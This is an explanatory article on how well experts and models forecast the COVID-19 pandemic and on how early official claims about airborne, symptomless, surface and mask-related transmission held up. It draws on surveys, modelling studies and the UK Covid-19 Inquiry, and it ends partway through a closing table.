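Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, report a survey of 140 experts and 2,086 other people in the UK. Almost all answered between April 7 and 12, 2020, two to three weeks into the first lockdown. The team recruited the experts, mostly statisticians, mathematical modelers, clinicians and epidemiologists, through social media. Everyone answered four questions about the situation at the end of the year, giving for each a best estimate and a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer.

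| Question | Median expert | Median layperson | Outcome | Experts whose range held the outcome | Laypeople whose range held it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 30,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections | 4 million | 250,000 | 6.4 million | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 10 | 50 | 4.6 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 | 40 | 11.8 | 57% | 20% |

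The median expert forecast was 30,000 deaths, 40% of the number that occurred. The official count passed that figure in early May, less than a month after the survey. The experts were also overconfident. Their ranges should have contained the outcome 75% of the time, but among the 93 experts who answered every question clearly, an average of only 1.8 ranges out of four did.

Laypeople averaged 0.5. Because some had misunderstood the instructions, the researchers looked separately at those who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test, who averaged 0.7. Skill with numbers explains little of the gap. Recchia and colleagues suggest that the experts had seen early estimates of the fatality rate. The experts' answers were also more internally consistent. The median expert's estimates of 30,000 deaths and 4 million infections imply 7.5 deaths per 1,000 infections, close to the 9.5 that the median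 expert gave directly. The median layperson's estimates imply 80 per 1,000, twice the direct answer of 40.

The experts' clearest mistake about deadliness was to expect almost the same fatality rate worldwide as in the UK. COVID-19 mainly kills old people, and the world's population is much younger than the UK's.

Deaths, the first outcome in the table, are the only outcome that was counted directly, and the count includes only people who died within 28 days of a positive test. The researchers took the fatality rates from estimates that Imperial College London published in October 2020, then divided deaths by the UK rate to estimate infections (75,346 ÷ 0.0118 ≈ 6.4 million). A rate of 0.9% would have given 8.4 million infections, and the median expert would have looked less accurate.

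The survey may exaggerate the experts' overconfidence, because people who state a best estimate first tend to choose a range too close to it, and the volunteers had little incentive to think hard. But narrow ranges are a common problem in this field. Only 37% of published forecasts of deaths in the 2014 Ebola outbreak fell within 50% of the actual number, and experts generally expected too many deaths.

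### The American panel

*An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) reports on 13 weekly surveys of specialists in modeling infectious disease, conducted in the United States from February to May 2020. Forty-one experts took part, about 19 in a typical week, and the researchers combined their answers into a single forecast for each question.

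Five of the surveys asked how many Americans would die of COVID-19 by the end of 2020. The combined forecasts ranged from 150,000 to a little over 250,000, all below the 336,802 deaths that the COVID Tracking Project compiled from state figures. Every forecast's interval (90% in the first four surveys and 80% in the last) contained the final figure, but some were extremely wide. The interval from late March had an upper limit of 1.7 million.

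Although the panel's forecast was wide, an official who wanted to know how bad the outbreak might get would have learned more from it than from a computer model that the federal government used. In mid-March, when fewer than 100 Americans had died, the panel gave a 66% chance of more than 100,000 deaths and about a 45% chance of more than 250,000. Later that month, the model predicted 81,000 deaths and an end to the outbreak by early August.

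The experts also forecast the number of confirmed cases at the end of each week. Their first four forecasts averaged 51% too low, and the remaining nine averaged 2.5% too high. The feedback they began receiving on March 9 about their earlier forecasts may have helped, but the epidemic's growth also slowed that spring. The later average is also small partly because large errors in opposite directions offset each other. Recchia and colleagues point out, for example, that the forecast of March 16–17 had an 80% interval of 7,061 to 24,180 cases, but the actual count that Sunday was 33,404.

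McAndrew and Reich report that their 90% intervals contained the true number of cases in all 13 weeks. Both accounts can be right, because a 90% interval is wider than an 80% one. McAndrew and Reich wondered whether the perfect record meant the intervals were too wide, but it is weak evidence of that. If the forecasts were independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have a 25% chance (0.9¹³) of the same result.

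The panel did much worse at estimating undiagnosed infections. Its combined estimates implied that tests were finding between 6% and 16% of all infections. Most models fitted a year later gave far higher totals, which for early March 2020 were hundreds of times the panel's estimates. Models published at the time had also underestimated infections, and the experts may have relied on them.

### How a linear pool works

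McAndrew and Reich combined the forecasts with a linear pool, which averages the probabilities that experts give to each possible outcome. If fₑ(x) is the probability that expert e gives to outcome x, and there are E experts, the pool is

f(x) = [f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_E(x)] / E.

Suppose five experts forecast the deaths in an epidemic. Each is sure the total will fall within a certain range and thinks every number in that range is equally likely. The ranges are 10,000 to 30,000, 30,000 to 50,000, 50,000 to 70,000, 70,000 to 90,000 and 90,000 to 110,000. If 75,000 people die, four of the five experts were sure of a range that didn't include the actual total. But an equally weighted average of their forecasts spreads the probability evenly from 10,000 to 110,000, and its 90% interval, from 15,000 to 105,000, includes 75,000.

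The pool is wider because it counts disagreement as uncertainty. For an equally weighted pool,

variance of the pool = average variance of the individual forecasts + variance of their means.

Overconfident experts give ranges that are too narrow, but pooling the ranges can correct for this if the experts disagree enough. Pooling can also overcorrect, as it does when every expert's range is already suitably wide.

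Something like the invented example happened in March 2020. Recchia and colleagues worked out from a published chart that 15 of the 18 experts had each given a highest figure below the actual number of American cases on March 29, which was 139,061. Only three experts had allowed for so many cases, so the pooled forecast could give that number or more a probability of at most 3/18, or 17%. Its 80% interval ended at 81,500. Pooling included the possibility but could not make it look likely, because nearly all the experts had erred in the same direction. The same limit explains the panel's poor estimates of undiagnosed infections.

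The experts' pooled forecast ranked in the top half for accuracy against their individual forecasts on 36 of 44 questions, though it was rarely the best. Its average rank was higher than that of any expert who completed at least ten surveys. Giving more weight to experts who had done well earlier did not significantly improve the pooled forecast, because the same people did not keep doing well.

### Computer models and a naive baseline

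From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from computer models. Teams submitted a range of possible values for cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead, which let the organizers score all the forecasts in the same way (McAndrew, Codi and colleagues, 2022, *Chimeric forecasting*).

Estee Cramer and colleagues later compared 27 models that had regularly forecast deaths up to October 2021 with a naive baseline. The baseline projected the latest weekly deaths forward, with a margin of error based on past changes. Only about two-thirds of the models were more accurate than the baseline. A forecast combining all the eligible models was the most consistently accurate, much as the pool of human experts had been. Errors in forecasts 20 weeks ahead were three to five times as large as in those one week ahead, which is a reason to judge less harshly the people who had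 to forecast December's deaths in March.

In Germany and Poland, a crowd of forecasters predicted cases more accurately than computer models did, but the models predicted deaths more accurately. Deaths follow cases by several weeks, so the models probably had more useful data for predicting deaths.

Gerlee, Jöud and colleagues (2022), in *Computational models predicting the early development of the COVID-19 pandemic in Sweden*, found that only four of the modelling studies published for that country in 2020 were accurate to within 20% on average. The two forecasts of intensive care demand in Stockholm that did reasonably well were versions of the same study and used data up to the peak or beyond it. The four forecasts that used only earlier data all did poorly. A model that fits an epidemic well after its peak may therefore have been little help to people preparing for it.

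### Imperial College's Report 9

Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College published Report 9, the most famous forecast of the pandemic, on March 16, 2020. They adapted a simulation of influenza in which people infect each other at home, at school or work, and in the wider community. They assumed that each infected person would initially infect 2.4 others and estimated that about 0.9% of infected people would die. In the simulation, if nobody did anything about the virus, 81% of people in Great Britain would catch it and about 510,000 would die. The simulated death toll for the United States was 2.2 million.

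The British total is easy to check roughly. Great Britain had about 65 million people; 81% of that is about 53 million, and 0.9% of 53 million is about 475,000. The simulation produced a somewhat different total, partly because it used a separate risk for each age group.

Ferguson's team had called the scenario with 510,000 deaths unlikely, because it assumed that governments would take no measures and people would not change their behavior. Neither assumption came true, so the much smaller number of people who died can't show whether the scenario was right, though critics often cite it as evidence that the model failed.

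Judged against later estimates, Report 9 was close on deadliness but underestimated how fast the virus spread. Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, estimated that each infected person in England had initially infected 2.8 others, above the highest value tested in Report 9, 2.6. They put the fatality rate at 1.00% at the start of the first wave and 0.79% by the end. Ferguson worked on both studies, so the team was partly checking its own work.

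A group at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine used a different model. *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 cases* (Davies, Kucharski and colleagues, 2020) projected 350,000 UK deaths in an unmitigated epidemic, with an interval of 170,000 to 480,000. Both groups expected a catastrophe, but their disagreement shows that the famous figure of 510,000 deaths was less certain than it sounded.

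Report 9 also compared policies. The team argued that isolating the sick, quarantining their households and protecting older people might halve deaths, but that patients would still overwhelm intensive care. Stricter measures could prevent that, but infections would rebound if governments relaxed them before a vaccine arrived. The warning about a rebound held up. England lifted most restrictions in the summer of 2020 and had a second national lockdown in November.

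On March 25, Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that, with the lockdown in place, British deaths were unlikely to exceed 20,000. The count passed that figure a month later. This may be partly because the lockdown did not protect care homes. Knock and colleagues estimated that infections in care homes kept rising after the lockdown began, and that care homes accounted for 28% of England's COVID-19 deaths up to August 1.

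American experts faced a similar problem with conditional forecasts. In late April 2020, McAndrew and Reich's panel predicted that Georgia would have about 1,044 new cases a day in mid-May if it loosened restrictions and 487 if it did not. The actual number was about 600. McAndrew and Reich treat the lower forecast as the relevant one because the state extended its stay-at-home order for people at high risk. But Georgia had already let gyms, hair salons and restaurants reopen. If that counts as loosening, the higher forecast applies, and it was much too high.

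### John Ioannidis's "fiasco"

The day after Report 9 appeared, the Stanford epidemiologist John Ioannidis warned in the health publication STAT that the pandemic might be a "once-in-a-century evidence fiasco". He argued that governments were taking drastic measures without knowing how many people had the virus or how many of them would die.

For evidence he turned to the *Diamond Princess*, a cruise ship whose passengers and crew had nearly all taken tests. Seven of about 700 infected people had died, or 1%, but many passengers were elderly. Adjusting for age, Ioannidis calculated a fatality rate of 0.125% for the general American population. He considered anything from 0.05% to 1% reasonable. He then wrote that if the rate was 0.3% and 1% of Americans caught the virus, about 10,000 would die:

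330 million × 0.01 × 0.003 ≈ 10,000.

The ship's figures were incomplete because some patients were still ill, and deaths eventually reached 14. But the assumption that only 1% of Americans would catch the virus contributed far more to the error. Even tripling the fatality rate would have raised the estimate to only about 30,000 deaths, less than a tenth of those counted by the end of the year.

Ioannidis has since defended the article as a plea for better data and noted that it also included a scenario with 40 million deaths worldwide. He had introduced the figure of 10,000 deaths with an "if", so it was not strictly a forecast. However, he said he did not espouse the pessimistic scenario, but called 0.3% a mid-range guess and added that 10,000 deaths would hardly stand out in an ordinary flu season. Readers had good reason to think he found the mild scenario more plausible. That spring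 he also estimated that fewer than 40,000 Americans would die of COVID-19 that season, and the count passed 40,000 in April.

Later in 2020, Ioannidis and two colleagues published *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, which blamed poor data and unrealistic assumptions for many bad predictions. The record of the early models partly supports that criticism. Ioannidis's best advice in March was to test random samples of the population. Britain's statistics office began doing so that spring, and its survey became one of the most trusted sources on how many people had the virus.

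### How deadly the virus was

Early estimates of the fatality rate varied widely, partly because they used different denominators. In early March 2020 the head of the World Health Organization said that about 3.4% of reported cases had died. This was accurate for reported cases but left out undiagnosed infections. Imperial researchers allowed for those infections and estimated an infection fatality rate of 0.66% in China, with an interval of 0.39% to 1.33%. Adjusting for Britain's older population gave the 0.9% in Report 9.

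In April 2020, a Stanford team that included Ioannidis reported antibody tests on about 3,300 people in Santa Clara County, California, and estimated that the virus killed 0.12% to 0.2% of the people it infected. Only 50 people had tested positive. If the test gave false positives for 1% of uninfected people, about 33 of those 50 results would have been wrong. The team had also recruited volunteers through Facebook, and people who suspected they had had the virus had more reason to sign up. Either problem would make infections look more common, and the virus less deadly, than they were.

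No single infection fatality rate was correct, because the share of infected people who died varied by time, place and population. One review of studies from 2020 found an average of 0.68%. A larger analysis, published in *The Lancet* in 2022, estimated that the worldwide rate fell from about 0.47% in April 2020 to 0.31% at the start of 2021. Ioannidis has published lower worldwide figures, including 0.15%. Knock and colleagues estimated that the rate at the start of the first wave was 0.63% in London and 1.00% across England. Their estimate for care home residents was 23%.

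Imperial's estimate has therefore held up for Great Britain in early 2020. It would have been badly wrong for a country with a young population, as the experts in the British survey showed when they applied a similar rate to the whole world.

### When a vaccine would arrive

In March 2020 Anthony Fauci, who directed the US government's infectious disease institute, said a vaccine would take a year to a year and a half. Many scientists thought this was optimistic. The fastest anyone had developed an entirely new vaccine was about four years, for mumps in the 1960s.

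In June 2020, researchers at McGill University asked 28 vaccine experts when the general public would be able to get a COVID-19 vaccine. Their best guess was around September 2021, and their more optimistic estimate was summer 2021. Britain approved and began using a vaccine in December 2020, and every American adult was eligible by April 19, 2021. The experts were too pessimistic about rich countries, but people in many poorer countries waited at least as long as predicted. Fauci's forecast was close for general access in the United States and a few months late for the first approval.

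Past vaccines were a poor guide to how long a COVID-19 vaccine would take, because financial caution caused much of the usual delay. A company normally waits for the results of one trial before paying for the next, and builds factories only once it knows the vaccine works. In 2020 governments covered much of the financial risk, so companies could overlap trials and build factories before the results were in. People had a strong reason to remove this obstacle, as they did with the missing payment system that Clifford Stoll noticed in 1995. Researchers had also worked on the underlying technology for decades.

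The wide spread of the virus also sped up the trials, because researchers can't measure a vaccine's protection until enough volunteers catch the disease. Pfizer's main analysis needed only 170 cases, and its trial reached that number within four months. Eight of those cases were in the vaccine group and 162 were in the placebo group.

### The UK inquiry and the 23,000 deaths

Britain's official inquiry into the pandemic concluded in its November 2025 report on political decisions that the government should have imposed the lockdown of March 23, 2020, one week earlier. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, modeling "shows" that this would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by July 1.

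The figure came from Knock and colleagues, who estimated that an earlier lockdown could have cut first-wave deaths from 48,600 to 25,600. Their interval for the 25,600 estimate was 15,900 to 38,400. Subtracting each end from 48,600 gives a range of about 10,000 to 33,000 deaths avoided, which the summary omitted.

In February 2026, Ed Humpherson, director general of the Office for Statistics Regulation, objected to the inquiry's executive summary in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry*. He wrote that the summary was too certain when it claimed that modeling had "established" a 48% reduction in deaths, and that it had misdescribed the scenario. Ferguson had confirmed that the model brought forward both the lockdown and the voluntary measures that the government had announced on March 16. Humpherson stressed that he was not questioning the inquiry's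 conclusions about timing.

In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the inquiry's secretary accepted that "established" was "too definitive" and noted that the full report had said an earlier lockdown "could have" saved 23,000 people. He promised stronger checks on future summaries. On the scenario, he replied that the published paper had not made the point about voluntary measures clear, and that the point did "not change the position" because the conclusion drew on all the evidence the inquiry had heard.

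That answer supports the general conclusion better than the specific number. Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths in England*, used a simpler model that shows why the scenario matters. They estimated that confirmed cases grew by about 21% a day at first and 6% a day under the voluntary measures, then shrank by about 4% a day under lockdown. Introducing both sets of measures a week earlier removes seven days of the fastest growth. Since 1.21⁷ is about 3.8, the epidemic would have been about 26% of its actual size, a reduction of 74%. They estimated that this would have prevented about 34,000 deaths by June 1.

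Bringing forward only the compulsory lockdown would instead replace a week of 6% daily growth with a week of 4% daily decline. Later daily cases would be about half as high, since (0.96 ÷ 1.06)⁷ is about 0.5. Earlier cases would not change, so the total would fall by less than half. The summary described this weaker policy but gave the result of a model in which both sets of measures came earlier.

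Critics of the lockdown reject the figure. UnHerd (2025) called the idea that one extra week could have nearly halved deaths "simply not credible", and cited a study that found no lower excess deaths in countries that locked down earlier. Cases growing by 21% a day double in less than four days, so the size of the effect alone is not a good reason to doubt it. A better objection is that people may have become more careful without being ordered to, in which case the models overstate the effect of the government's measures. UnHerd also pointed to Sweden, where modelers had predicted enormous losses without a lockdown. Swedes changed their behavior, so their experience doesn't test Report 9's unmitigated scenario, but it suggests that voluntary caution can achieve some of the effect of a legal order.

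Even if the estimate of 23,000 is right for the first wave, it may overstate the lives saved over the whole year. Knock and colleagues warned that, unless the government had also acted earlier in the autumn, an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave because fewer people would have had immunity.

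## Early judgments on how COVID-19 spreads

Forecasters could estimate COVID-19 deaths without knowing exactly how the virus spread, but people deciding whether to open a window, disinfect the groceries or wear a mask needed to know. Health officials gave answers within weeks, and later evidence overturned or weakened several of them. The best documented of these answers is the World Health Organization's statement that the virus was not airborne, because the scientists who disputed it have published an account of their exchanges with the organization.

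The WHO tweeted "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne" on March 28, 2020 (reprinted in TheCable, 2020). In a longer version, *Coronavirus* (2020), the WHO said that the droplets people cough out are "too heavy to hang in the air". It called the claim that the virus is airborne incorrect and asked readers to "help stop misinformation".

Five days earlier, one of the WHO's regional directors had been more careful, saying that airborne spread "has not been reported" and that the virus "appears to spread mostly through respiratory droplets", according to M3 India. The evidence gave good reasons to be unsure about airborne spread, but it did not justify the stronger wording, which told the public that the question was settled. WHO's scientific brief of March 29, *Modes of transmission of virus causing COVID-19* (2020), cited an analysis of 75,465 Chinese cases that had not reported airborne spread,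 and two studies that had found no trace of the virus in the air around patients. It discounted an experiment in which the virus survived in the air for three hours, because the machine's spray did not resemble a cough, and it called for more studies.

### Droplets and aerosols

When people breathe, talk or cough, they release particles of fluid. Large droplets soon fall to the ground, while smaller particles, called aerosols, can stay in the air. In still air, a small particle's falling speed grows roughly with the square of its width. A particle 5 microns (thousandths of a millimeter) across takes about half an hour to fall 1.5 meters, while one 100 microns across takes about six seconds.

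The WHO put the boundary between aerosols and droplets at 5 microns. Jimenez, Marr and colleagues (2022) put it at about 100 microns in *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission*. A 100-micron particle holds 8,000 times as much fluid as a 5-micron one. Particles below about 30 microns can float for more than a minute. Those between 30 and 100 microns settle sooner, but people nearby can still inhale them. Anything much larger can infect someone only by landing in the eyes, nose or mouth. In conversation, a droplet needs to be about 300 microns wide to travel more than 60 centimeters.

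The engineer William Wells had published roughly the right boundary in 1934. Some of Jimenez's co-authors researched the history of the mistake and traced it to the 1960s, when tuberculosis was the only disease that doctors widely accepted as airborne. Tuberculosis has to reach the deepest part of the lungs to infect someone, and only particles smaller than about 5 microns get that far. Medical writers seem to have confused the size that reaches the deep lung with the size that stays in the air.

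Part of the dispute was about the word "airborne". Doctors generally used it for infection over long distances, whereas aerosol scientists used it for any infection that people inhale. The WHO's fact check warned that people within a meter of a patient could be infected by "breathing in the virus", which an aerosol scientist would call airborne spread. The choice of word mattered in practice because hospitals give staff respirators, which seal around the face, for diseases they class as airborne and looser surgical masks for the rest. British hospital guidance, which the public inquiry later released as *COVID-19* (2024), used the 5-micron definition and called for airborne precautions only during procedures thought to produce aerosols, such as putting a breathing tube into a patient.

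### From the 2020 appeal to the 2024 terminology

Lidia Morawska, who studies aerosols at Queensland University of Technology, had been trying to publish a warning about airborne spread since February 2020. *COVID-19 and Airborne Transmission* (Morawska, Bahnfleth and colleagues, 2023) reports that a journal editor replied on April 1 that authorities already acknowledged the possibility of airborne spread. The WHO had denied that possibility four days earlier.

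That same day, Morawska emailed the WHO a petition from 36 experts in fields including aerosol physics, virology and building engineering. An official phoned within the hour, and the two sides held a tense conference call on April 3. The WHO rejected the experts' argument in writing on April 16, citing the support of "many independent international experts".

The group then wrote an open letter, which two journals rejected. A reviewer objected in June that cases were falling in many countries that had taken no measures against spread over several meters, and that this gave "reasonable assurance" that contact and perhaps large droplets were mainly responsible. But those countries had told people to keep apart, and many had closed bars, offices and schools. These measures also reduce how much of other people's breath a person inhales, so the fall in cases could not show which route mattered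 most. A third journal published the letter on July 6 with the support of 239 scientists, and the WHO responded the next day.

| Date | The WHO's public or written position |
|---|---|
| March 28, 2020 | The virus "is NOT airborne". |
| April 16, 2020 | Airborne spread is "predominantly opportunistic" and mainly limited to certain medical procedures. |
| July 7–9, 2020 | Evidence of airborne spread is "emerging", and it is one of several possible routes. |
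| April 30, 2021 | Aerosols are an important route, though officials avoid the word "airborne". |
| December 23, 2021 | People can inhale the virus both near an infected person and farther away, and either can be called airborne transmission. |
| April 2024 | Experts should stop using a single size to separate droplets from aerosols. |

The WHO's concession of July 2020 was only partial. Morawska and colleagues note that the revised brief described droplet spread with much more certainty than airborne spread. The WHO also began promoting ventilation later that year without clearly explaining that the virus was in the air. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) posted an acknowledgment of airborne spread in September 2020, removed it three days later, and accepted airborne spread in May 2021.

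The WHO's chief scientist, Soumya Swaminathan, said in November 2022 that the organization should have called the virus airborne "much earlier", based on the evidence available. In a 2024 report written with health agencies and scientists from several disciplines, the WHO recommended the phrase "infectious respiratory particles" for particles of all sizes.

In Britain, a panel of experts concluded with high confidence in July 2022 that the evidence supported airborne transmission. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 3 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, published in March 2026, the initial guidance on infection control in hospitals "was flawed" because it assumed that the virus spread by contact and did not properly consider airborne spread. The summary simplifies the guidance, which also covered droplets and, for certain procedures, aerosols. But the main criticism is fair, because staff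 doing ordinary work near coughing patients did not get the protection an airborne disease calls for.

The March 28 statement therefore did not hold up, but experts still disagree about how much of the spread is airborne. Jimenez and colleagues consider airborne spread the main route. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer during the pandemic, told the inquiry in 2024 that this was still uncertain.

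### Why the error lasted

Jimenez and colleagues argue that experts were slow to accept that COVID-19 was airborne because medicine had reacted against an older mistake. For most of recorded history, doctors in Europe thought that many diseases came from miasma, or bad air. In the 19th century, researchers found that contaminated water spread cholera, unwashed hands spread childbed fever and mosquitoes spread malaria, so by 1900 it seemed backward to blame disease on the air.

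The American health official Charles Chapin completed the change with a 1910 book. He wanted people to guard against touch and close contact, and complained that this was impossible to teach while they were "firmly convinced that the air is the chief vehicle of infection". He had little evidence against airborne spread, but argued that the lack of evidence for it justified setting it aside. He also attributed infection at close range to sprayed droplets. But aerosols are also most concentrated near the person who breathes them out, so both explanations predict that people nearby will be infected most often, and that pattern does not favor either one.

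Researchers repeated this mistake for decades. Alexander Langmuir, who later led epidemiology at the CDC, described a study in which the US military reduced crowding in barracks and soldiers fell ill less often. He took this as evidence for droplet spread, because he expected spacing to make no difference to an airborne disease.

By then, scientists had to prove that a disease was airborne, but not that it spread by droplets. To convince doctors that tuberculosis was airborne, Wells and two colleagues piped air from a hospital ward to 150 guinea pigs for two years. About three animals a month caught the disease, but none did in a second group whose air had first passed under germ-killing ultraviolet light. Doctors took about seventy years to accept that measles and chickenpox were airborne too, and did so only after outbreaks among patients who had never shared a room. Jimenez and colleagues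 cite a review that found no direct evidence that large droplets were the route of transmission for any disease.

The same unequal standard affected the WHO's work on COVID-19. It commissioned a review of airborne transmission that counted only live virus collected from the air as evidence. Researchers had never collected live pathogens from the air for tuberculosis, measles or chickenpox, all of which the WHO accepts as airborne. By 2022 the WHO had not published a similar review of the evidence for droplets.

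The assumption that a disease spreads by droplets can last a long time if officials will call the disease airborne only when they can rule out every other route. Almost no outbreak meets that standard, because in most outbreaks the patients have also stood near each other or touched the same door handle. Each outbreak is then recorded as consistent with droplets, so the case for droplets seems to grow stronger even though nobody has tested it.

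The committees' membership made the error harder to correct. Jimenez and colleagues write that the WHO's review of airborne spread had no input from aerosol scientists. In Britain, a group of infection control specialists called the "IPC Cell" wrote the hospital guidance. Barry Jones, a doctor who chaired an alliance of health workers' organizations, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) that a warning from a group of scientists advising the government "was ignored". He said the group had warned on April 14, 2020, that aerosols probably spread the virus and that the right boundary between aerosols and droplets was 100 microns.

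Jimenez's team had a stake in the argument. Its 23 members include Morawska, several others who signed the petition, and Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist of protest who had criticized the WHO in the press. Their historical account also can't be the whole explanation, because the CDC and its European counterpart inherited the same medical tradition, yet in March 2020 both recommended airborne precautions for anyone caring for a COVID-19 patient. Jimenez and colleagues accept that shortages, the cost of ventilation and a wish to save face may have contributed, and nobody can say how much each mattered.

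### The case for the health agencies

The UK Health Security Agency, which succeeded Public Health England, defended the early guidance before the inquiry. UKHSA (2025) argued that officials facing a new virus had to start from what they knew about its relatives, SARS and MERS, and that early Chinese research pointed to spread by droplets and contact. It added that no single discovery had shown the virus was airborne, that the evidence had accumulated gradually, and that a public body had a duty not to make claims it could not support.

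The WHO can also argue that its job is to tell 194 member states what experts agree on, not to take sides in an unresolved dispute. If it announced every plausible finding, it would often have to retract one, and governments might stop listening. This is a good argument for saying little, but it does not justify the tweet, in which the WHO took a side and called the other one misinformation. Experts had not reached a consensus, and the WHO's own brief showed this the next day by listing the agencies that advised otherwise.

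The most practical consideration was that hospitals were short of respirators, and few had enough rooms with the special ventilation used for airborne diseases. Some campaigners suspect that shortages influenced the British guidance, but Susan Hopkins, then UKHSA's chief medical adviser, rejected this at the inquiry. In any case, a shortage justifies rationing respirators but not denying that they would help. In March 2020 the CDC recommended respirators and accepted surgical masks when supplies ran out, which kept the question of whether respirators help separate from the supply problem.

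The inquiry wants to reverse the burden of proof. Its chair, Baroness Hallett (2026), recommended that future guidance cover every plausible route until evidence rules it out, and that experts in how viruses spread sit alongside clinicians on the body that writes it. If this becomes an equally rigid default, it could waste scarce equipment on routes that turn out not to matter. A better rule would take account of cost. If a route has probability *p* of being important, a precaution against it costs *C*, and the precaution would prevent harm worth *L* if the route is important, then it is worth taking when

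*p* × *L* > *C*.

Opening a window takes so little effort that a small chance of airborne spread would have justified it in March 2020. Respirators were scarce, so giving one to every nurse required either more confidence that the virus was airborne or a larger supply.

### Spread by people without symptoms

Experts were also slow to accept how much people without symptoms spread the virus, but they voiced their doubts more cautiously. According to UKHSA, Public Health England recognized on January 28, 2020 that people without symptoms could spread the virus, although expert opinion held that they were unlikely to be the main source of infection. The same day, the American health official Anthony Fauci said that people without symptoms had never driven an outbreak of a respiratory virus.

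Fauci was reasoning from past outbreaks, and the 2003 SARS outbreak supported him. People with SARS were most infectious well after they became ill, so health workers could contain the outbreak by isolating the sick. People with COVID-19 are often most infectious around the day their symptoms begin, and some never develop symptoms. Public Health England's study of six London care homes over Easter 2020 found that people without symptoms were probably passing on the virus.

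Michael Johansson and colleagues at the CDC later estimated that 59% of infections came from people who had no symptoms at the time. They assumed that 30% of infected people never develop symptoms, and that these people are 75% as infectious as the others. Their share of infections is then

(0.30 × 0.75) ÷ (0.30 × 0.75 + 0.70 × 1) ≈ 24%.

The other 35% came from people who became ill later. The total depends on the assumptions, and other researchers have estimated that people who never develop symptoms are much less infectious. But nearly all researchers now accept that symptomless spread was common enough that isolating only the sick could not contain the virus. In 2022 the High Court in London ruled that the government had acted unlawfully in 2020 by failing to consider this risk when hospitals discharged patients to care homes.

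### Infection from surfaces

In its fact check, the WHO told people to disinfect surfaces they touched often. The advice had some basis, since researchers had found traces of the virus on surfaces in a patient's room. The experiment that the WHO discounted as evidence of airborne spread had also found that the virus could survive on plastic for up to three days. Many people began to disinfect their groceries.

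For a contaminated surface to infect someone, enough live virus has to survive on it, move to a hand and then reach the eyes, nose or mouth. The microbiologist Emanuel Goldman pointed out in July 2020 that laboratory studies had often started with far more virus than a patient would likely leave behind. In April 2021 the CDC estimated that a single contact with a contaminated surface had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an infection.

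Surfaces may still help spread the virus in homes. A study of London households published in 2023 found that people were more likely to catch the virus when researchers detected it on shared surfaces or on the infected person's hands. But someone who leaves more virus on surfaces probably also exhales more of it, so this does not prove that surfaces caused the infections. The early warning was right that infection from surfaces was possible but greatly overstated its importance.

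### Masks for the public

At the end of March 2020, the head of the WHO's emergencies program told CNN that there was "no specific evidence" that mass mask-wearing had "any potential benefit". The CDC recommended cloth face coverings within days, and the WHO endorsed masks for the public in June. People still argue about whether "masks work", partly because the phrase can refer to the effect of the material, of asking people to wear it, or of a law that requires it.

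The clearest evidence comes from laboratory tests, which show that masks catch some of the particles people breathe in and out. An American N95 respirator must filter at least 95% of particles about 0.3 microns across, which are among the hardest to catch. Surgical masks also filter many particles, but air leaks around their edges, and cloth masks vary widely in how well they filter. The WHO official was right that there was little direct evidence about whole populations, but laboratory evidence existed before the pandemic, so he was wrong to deny any *potential* benefit.

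**Trials** measure the effect of giving people masks or encouraging their use. People forget masks, wear them badly and take them off at home, so the effect is usually smaller than in a laboratory. In a Danish trial in the spring of 2020, 1.8% of those advised to wear surgical masks outside the home caught the virus, compared with 2.1% of the control group. The result was compatible with anything from a 46% reduction in infections to a 23% increase. Few other Danes wore masks then, so the trial could not show whether masks protect people other than the wearer.

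A much larger trial, covering about 340,000 adults in Bangladesh, promoted masks in some villages and not in others. The promotion raised mask-wearing from 13% to 42%, and symptomatic infections confirmed by blood tests fell by about 9%. The results were clearer for surgical masks than for cloth ones. If the benefit grew in proportion to use, going from no one wearing a mask to everyone wearing one might cut such infections by about a third (9% ÷ 0.29 ≈ 31%), but nobody has tested this.

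In 2023 the health research organization Cochrane published a review that pooled the available trials, many of them from before the pandemic. It concluded that wearing masks in the community probably makes little or no difference to respiratory illness. Commentators took this as proof that masks do not work, but Cochrane's editor-in-chief called that reading inaccurate and the results inconclusive. A Norwegian trial published in 2024 found that 8.9% of people asked to wear surgical masks in public reported a respiratory infection over two weeks, compared with 12.2% of those not asked to. Participants knew which group they were in, which may have affected what they reported.

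Mask policy is harder still to assess. Governments often introduced mask rules together with other measures when cases were rising, so simple comparisons between places are misleading. Someone can accept the laboratory results and the Bangladeshi trial and still oppose a rule for schoolchildren, for example because masks make it harder to learn to speak and read.

Researchers also disagree about masks in hospitals. A trial of about 1,000 health workers found no clear difference between N95 respirators and surgical masks, but it could not exclude a substantial advantage for either. Jones's alliance, CATA (2026), rejects Hopkins's claim that respirators are no more effective in practice. The British Occupational Hygiene Society objects to the inquiry's request for more research. Its *COVID-19 Inquiry Report Leaves UK Unprepared for Future Airborne Threats, Experts Warn* argues that hospitals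 already use respirators against other airborne diseases, so staff should not have to wait. Each side again places the burden of proof on the other, asking it for the decisive trial.

### Facts and advice

The advice that officials based on these four claims often lasted longer than the claims themselves.

| Early claim | Present verdict | Early advice | What became of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
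| The virus is not airborne. | Failed | Keep at least a meter from others. | Distance still helps, but it is not enough in a stuffy room. |
| People without symptoms are not a major source of infection. | Failed | Isolate people who are ill. | This is still sensible, but it misses many infectious people. |
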